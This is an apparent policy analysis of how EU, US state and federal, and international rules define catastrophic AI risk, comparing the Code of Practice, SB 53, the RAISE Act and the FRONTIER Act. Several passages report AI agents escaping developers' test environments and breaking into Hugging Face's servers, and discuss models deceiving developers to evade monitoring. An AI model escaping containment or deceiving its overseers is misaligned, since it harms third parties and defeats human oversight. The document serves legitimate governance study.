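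This is a good defence as long as officials have time for the next stage. Suppose 200 models pass the threshold and 190 of them are well behind the frontier. If each of those 190 takes two weeks to clear, the work would take one person 380 weeks, or more than seven years. The Code's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. A unit of that size could manage the work, but it would take staff away from the models that matter most. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and in July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

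Another gap concerns specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a biological model that meets or exceeds many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk. However, the model must first count as "general-purpose", which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. One of the Act's recitals may support a broad reading of that term, and the paper concludes that the law is ambiguous about biological models. Turchin and Denkenberger had warned that a narrow system could cause a catastrophe, but the capability scheme could exempt such a system because it is narrow.

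### How the Code's list shrank to four risks

The Act leaves providers a great deal to work out, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from companies and campaigners. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The risks that every signatory must assess changed between drafts:

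| Version | Risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
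| Final text, July 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN attacks or accidents; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

The European Commission's first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development and make that development unpredictable. The second draft moved it under loss of oversight. The final text lists it as an ability that might lead to loss of control or another risk. A company whose models make research much faster while staff remain firmly in charge may therefore have no specified risk to assess, even if its progress drives rivals to hurry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set separate thresholds for automated research in their own policies.

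The removal of discrimination caused more controversy. In March 2025 the drafters moved it, along with privacy, to a list of optional risks. They reasoned that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws deal better with these harms. CDT, a digital rights group, disagreed in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and that the other laws have gaps. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply if a company builds a biased model into a product outside the high-risk tier.

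CDT also cited research in which larger models were better at processing African-American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is evidence that a discriminatory harm can grow with capability, but it doesn't quite meet the drafters' test, because smaller models also discriminate and the harm is therefore not specific to the frontier. The drafters' reading of "specific" is better than CDT's, but CDT has the stronger argument about the consequences, because a risk that one law leaves to others may end up with no one responsible for it. Campaigners added in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify.

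Under the final text, signatories must draw on a longer set of examples, including discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentrated power, when they look for further systemic risks. They have to analyse one of these only if they conclude that it is specific to high-impact capabilities and meets the rest of the definition of systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise, and finds that the descriptions of the four specified risks hardly mention fundamental rights, except in the one on manipulation.

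### Cyber offence, from identification to acceptance

Suppose a provider that has signed the Code is preparing a model with a talent for finding flaws in software. For cyber offence, the provider would work through these steps:

1. *Identification.* Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the provider must assess it however small it thinks the danger is. It writes scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to find an unknown flaw in the software of an electricity grid.
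2. *Analysis.* It studies past attacks and the abilities of other models, then tests its own model with state-of-the-art methods. Some tests must be open-ended, to bring out abilities that nobody expected. The provider maps the path from a criminal's request to a blackout, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. *Acceptance.* It compares the results with tiers of capability that it has defined beforehand, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
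4. *Mitigation.* If the risk is unacceptable, the provider withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. *Reporting.* Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

A provider may estimate a risk as a verbal score or a range of figures. If it estimates a 2 to 5 per cent chance each year of an attack costing €100 million to €1 billion, the expected loss is €2 million to €50 million a year. The Code does not set an acceptable figure, so two providers could reach opposite decisions from the same estimate.

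The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The safety margin allows for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that users get around. Suppose the highest tier begins when a model completes 50 per cent of a set of simulated attacks on well-protected systems, and better tools usually add 15 percentage points after testing. A careful provider would then treat a score of 35 per cent as reaching the tier.

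Signatories commit to continue development, release or use only if they have judged the risks acceptable. This promise is firmer than the one in Anthropic's current policy, which commits the company to delay only under certain competitive conditions. But each provider defines its own tiers. The second draft included a request for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, but the final provision on tiers does not. The AI Office can compare the companies' frameworks itself because it receives all of them without redactions, while the public may see only a summary of each.

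The Code's requirements also go beyond some companies' own policies. Among the policies compared earlier, only Google DeepMind's has thresholds corresponding to all four specified risks. Anthropic's has none for cyberattacks or manipulation, so the company would have to define tiers for those risks in another document. The evaluation group METR has published an example of such a document, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

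After release, the provider must monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Lawyers describe the legal value of complying with the Code in different ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that compliance brings a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. Under the Code's own objectives, however, adherence can help a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act but is not conclusive evidence of it, so a provider that follows every step could still face an investigation.

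### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to providers whose turnover is below €500 million.

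The agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code, became the first major test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. The AI Office then asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

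KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that officials planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It has imposed no penalty.

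### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

The companies' best defence may be that the rules did not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model being tested falls outside the definition, its developer has no systemic-risk duties for that model. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

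The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A defender of the exemption could reply that the word still covers the development of new versions of a model already on sale. Both readings are plausible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes its general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

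The answer may differ between models. The Code's glossary generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, which supports the Commission's case on the tested models that were already on sale. OpenAI's unreleased research prototype is a stronger candidate for the exemption. Its agents acted in the real world, but nobody had planned a real-world test.

A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that view, a developer's duties begin when its containment fails, so the Commission could punish an escape but would have difficulty requiring the precautions that might have prevented it. Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.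 That theory would make the law useful before an escape, but the Commission would have to apply the Act at the stage its own official had called exempt.

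## Threat categories in United States law, 2024 to 2026

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define a catastrophe by a number of victims, a dollar figure and a short list of things the AI model must do for a scenario to count. A company can check a scenario against these laws more easily than against the European Union's definition of systemic risk, which gives no number of deaths or sum of money. But the state definitions exclude any scenario that lacks a required element. Congress has not yet passed a comparable law, though its members introduced several bills in 2026.

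### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train and using more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as to expensive modifications of those models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines "critical harm" as any of the following, if a covered model causes it or materially enables it:

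1. A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causes mass casualties.
2. One or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
4. Some other grave harm to public safety is of comparable severity.

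The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the last item on its list of harms was open-ended. Before training began, developers would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance each year.

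Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. A law that met both objections would have to cover more models but fewer uses. It would then resemble the EU's use-based tiers, which fit general-purpose models badly.

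Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill described, and that large models might make this easier.

### What counts as a catastrophe under SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill on their June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses the July draft of the bill, in which a catastrophe had to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

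By September the legislature had lowered the number of people to 50 and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed other changes that answered opponents' concerns. Lawmakers had dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing its predecessor.

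In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that meets all these conditions:

1. A developer's work with a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm. This includes developing, storing, using and deploying the model.
2. More than 50 people would die or be seriously hurt, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
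3. It would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both the specified harm and the specified model behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the two as alternatives, which would make any possible escape by a model a catastrophic risk.

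The law also excludes some risks. Developers need not count risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful federal government activity is also excluded, so the law could fail to cover a military disaster involving a frontier model. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed.

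### Who has duties, and what they are

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Such a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

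Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect model weights and manage models they use internally. They send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

SB 53 does not prescribe thresholds or safeguards, but it requires a company to comply with the framework it writes, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can weaken a framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. By 2026, Anthropic had replaced many of its firm commitments with statements of intent, which are harder to violate under SB 53.

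Only large developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company earning $500 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent. Publicity and whistleblower protections may therefore influence companies more than the fine does.

### A weapon, an escape and many small thefts

Suppose a frontier model guides someone with little training through making and releasing a nerve agent, and 60 people die. SB 53 covers this risk if it was foreseeable and material. The developer might argue that each fact was already public, but that defence would probably fail if the model had combined facts from dozens of papers and corrected the attacker's mistakes, because no public source would offer help in a similar form. The law would not cover an equally helpful model trained with less compute than its threshold of 10²⁶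 operations. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, took about a twenty-fifth of that to train.

Now suppose that an agent escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Repairs cost $200,000 and nobody is hurt. The developer may have to address the danger in its framework, because a similar escape could cause much greater harm. However, the event itself is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it belongs to one of these groups:

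- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- Loss of control causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list does not cover the escape unless the agent deceived its developer in this way. The July draft would have required the developer to report it, because loss of control was reportable in that draft if it damaged property. The final wording leaves out escapes that people discover before anyone is hurt, which are some of the most useful warnings.

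The definition also misses harm that accumulates slowly. If unsupervised agents steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, the total loss is $2 billion, but no single theft comes close to $1 billion. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as a single incident, but this is less likely because the legislature deleted the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct".

The cases come out differently under successive texts. The last column covers a federal bill introduced in 2026:

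| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, July draft | SB 53, final | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent kills 60 | Probably a critical harm | Too few victims | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Agent escapes and does $200,000 of damage | Probably reportable | Reportable | Usually not reportable | Reportable |
| 100,000 thefts total $2 billion | Probably a critical harm | Probably a catastrophe | Missed | Missed |

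Under the single-incident rule, SB 53 doesn't require developers to look for patterns of theft involving their models. Yet the developer may be the only organisation able to see the whole pattern, since a fraud victim sees one theft and the local police see a few. Defenders of the rule can argue that it gives companies a clear boundary and that ordinary criminal law already covers theft, which is reasonable as far as punishment is concerned. Restoring the deleted words would close most of the gap in detection without making developers responsible for every crime that involves their models.

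Many structural risks would still fall outside the definition. In the Delphi study, the five risks with the highest average severity included competition between developers, centralised power and false information. SB 53 covers these only if they lead to a single incident of a listed kind, so a gradual loss of democratic control would not count, however many people it affected.

### New York and Illinois

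In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was much stricter than SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they found posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But harm counted only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's actions and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

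Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments in March 2026. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

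Illinois adopted virtually the same definition in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The 10²⁶ and $500 million triggers also match California's. The main differences, drawn largely from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
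| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California relies on an emergency agency and on its attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty.

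The audits are the most important addition. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between a developer and its auditor, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. This partly addresses the complaint that companies judge their own models, because an outsider can establish whether a company kept its promises. But if a company fully complied with a weak framework, the auditor would still have to report compliance.

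Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in every state. A common standard saves companies from reconciling different definitions of catastrophe, but it also repeats the omissions in California's law. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same list of incidents as California's law, so an escape that injures no one would usually go unreported there too, despite the shorter deadline.

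### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. They later divided it into 11 bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's harm thresholds and its single-incident rule. It extends the weapons category to cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cites a model's then-recent escape from its developer's test environment as the kind of event that should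 not stay secret, though it might have under SB 53.

The bill has three tiers of developer:

- *Frontier developers* have trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations.
- *Large frontier developers* have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- *Very large frontier developers* have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

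The spending test would catch a company that is investing heavily before it has many customers, which SB 53's revenue test could miss. For the top tier, the outside assessors would also have to do more than check promises. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model is likely to bring benefits worth $300 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion:

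expected loss = 0.1 × $1 trillion = $100 billion

The benefits exceed the expected loss, so the model could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Such a test also combines everyone's gains and losses, although the people who benefit from a model may not be those it harms. A separate limit on the probability of catastrophe would prevent a model with this level of risk from passing.

A new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from a gradual expansion of the law, but once better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them.

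### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
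2. A provisional order can then last up to 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The company can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Orders would normally cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not use either to avoid an order.

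The bill loosely defines its trigger, "imminent catastrophic risk", as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is only the foreseeable possibility of harm. Under a literal reading, a risk could therefore be "present" today even if the harm was years away. A court would probably give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be close.

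### Replacing the state laws

In return for these federal rules, the bill would prevent states from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

The June draft went further and would have blocked, for three years, state laws on the development of any AI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Republican Representative Erin Houchin warns that a patchwork of fifty state laws could leave the United States behind China. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that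 states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled.

Houchin's warning is weak for frontier safety because the states have already copied one another. Carson's objection is also weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against the June draft, because the Act would replace most state duties with stronger ones. The main loss would be the states' freedom to respond if a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing. Illinois law offers a compromise, since it already accepts compliance with an equivalent federal standard if that standard includes audits.

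By mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Frank Pallone is in line to take over the committee that holds the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what form the new majority's AI legislation would take. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

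### Bills to shut down or ban

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act and faces the same deadline. The Kill Switch Act's reporting duty excludes events during structured testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The FRONTIER Act is better drafted on this point because it exempts only deception that a test was designed to elicit, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control during a test.

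Compulsory shutdown is an older idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop the training and operation of any model they controlled. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to publishing models openly. The requirement did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, so it was less of a barrier than they suggested, but it also would not have covered stolen copies.

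Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The definition matters more in a ban than in a reporting law, because a developer needs to know before training whether the resulting system would be illegal. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, while other writers define it by comparison with the best humans. Regulators could not safely wait until a system is built to check whether it meets either definition.

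A workable ban would therefore need a proxy that inspectors can measure, such as training compute or the share of AI research that machines do without people. Lawmakers would have to set the limit well below the level at which they expect danger, which would probably prohibit some harmless systems. A definition based on comparison with humans has another weakness, because AI abilities are so uneven. A system could be dangerous because it is superhuman at hacking and AI research, yet fall outside a definition that requires superiority in almost every field.

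### Executive action on model releases

The executive branch has meanwhile acted without such a statute. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that, under the order, the government asks some companies for up to 30 days to review their frontier models before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

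Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

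The order imposes no general duty to obtain permission, so the review is not licensing in the ordinary legal sense. But companies have good reason to treat a request for review as compulsory after the government has kept a competitor's best products off the market for 19 days. Lawfare's description is accurate in that respect.

A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which abilities would lead the government to object, or whether it treats rival companies alike.

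The FRONTIER Act would give much of this power a clearer legal basis. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. However, they might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws. By July 2026, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier AI law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the Illinois law more exposed to a challenge because of its audit requirement.

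### The lawsuit seeking a halt

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

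These claims do not depend on SB 53's definition of catastrophe, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that a single incident would cause $1 billion of damage. The companies can argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose disclosure over prohibition. The plaintiffs can point out that SB 53's duties add to obligations under other laws and do not replace them.

The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but they do not establish how likely the danger is or that stopping five companies would prevent it, since developers elsewhere could continue. A judge might also hesitate to settle national technology policy through a general law on business practices. A narrower order, such as one requiring specific safeguards, would be easier to justify than a halt.

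### Legislating on speculative threats

Lawmakers face what the International AI Safety Report calls an evidence dilemma. Rules made early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait, AI may improve so suddenly that society has no time to prepare.

The Assembly committee's July analysis cited two experiments as grounds for acting. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students tested how much chatbots could help untrained people make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four potential pathogens and explained how to obtain DNA from companies that might not screen orders. In 2022, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design system so that it selected for toxicity, and within six hours it produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons.

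Neither experiment involved making a weapon, which requires materials and laboratory skill as well as information. They show that the danger is plausible, but not that a catastrophe is likely. The drug-design system also supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because it was a specialised tool that a law on very large general-purpose models would not cover. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require further legislation.

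How much evidence a law needs should depend on what it costs and how easily lawmakers can reverse it. Suppose that reporting and audits cost five developers $10 million each a year. To prevent an expected loss equal to that $50 million, the law would have to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by the following amounts:

for a $1 billion loss: $50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5 percentage points

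for a $100 billion loss: $50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.05 percentage points

The law would be hard to justify if every catastrophe only just met SB 53's definition, but much easier if some could be a hundred times worse. A ban on superintelligence would impose a far greater burden, so it needs stronger evidence of either a high probability of disaster or a much larger disaster.

Critics of early regulation worry that it will stifle innovation and that rules written for today's models will soon be outdated. These objections are stronger against fixed technical requirements than against transparency rules. Reporting duties are a sensible response to the dilemma because they also produce the evidence that legislators lack. On this reasoning, SB 53 should require reports of escapes and other near misses before anyone is injured, as the FRONTIER Act would. Such reports would be a small burden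 on developers, and they could show whether a threat that lawmakers call speculative is becoming more likely.

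## International reports, declarations and proposed institutions, 2023 to 2026

Laws in the European Union and the American states bind companies that do business there, but a pathogen or a runaway agent can cross any border. Governments have therefore tried since 2023 to deal with the most serious AI threats together. They soon agreed on which threats to worry about, but by December 2026 they still had no common limit on what a developer may build. Agreeing on the threats required almost no concessions, but a government that accepts a limit may fall behind a rival that cheats or never signed.

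### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first list came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They agreed more on which topics mattered than on how likely the risks were. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, one politician told the other delegates that there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

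Later documents named different threats and asked for different things:

| Document | Main threats | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity; also human rights, fairness and privacy | Further talks and shared research |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Work towards common thresholds for severe risk |
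| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | A voluntary promise to set thresholds and respect them |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, effects on work and the environment | Cooperation on those subjects |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, social and "cognitive" harm | Voluntary guidance for developers, users and regulators |

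None of the five creates a legal duty. The Seoul company commitments came closest to setting a limit. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which harms become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Each company could decide what was intolerable. The sixteen included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

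TVC News reports that governments and companies had agreed to use the February 2025 summit in Paris to define red lines, meaning risk thresholds that would require an international response. France instead renamed it the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that talk of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised" and that presentations on security threats were moved to hotels around the city.

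The final text, published by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), calls for AI to be safe and trustworthy but sets no thresholds. China signed it, while the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. A stricter text might have won over Britain but would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

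### Three kinds of risk in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition. Its published list of the countries and organisations that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

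- *Malicious use*: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- *Malfunctions*: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- *Systemic risks*: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The strength of the evidence varies widely, even within a category. Under malicious use, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. In another, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking with another person. Evidence about weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, but nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders attackers.

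In this scheme, loss of control requires an AI system that has the abilities to undermine human control, tends to use them that way, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than the *passive* kind, in which people gradually come to rely on AI for important decisions.

The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. This assessment used evidence published before December 2025 and quickly became dated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not cause loss of control as the report defines it, but they make the gap between existing and necessary abilities look smaller than it did in February.

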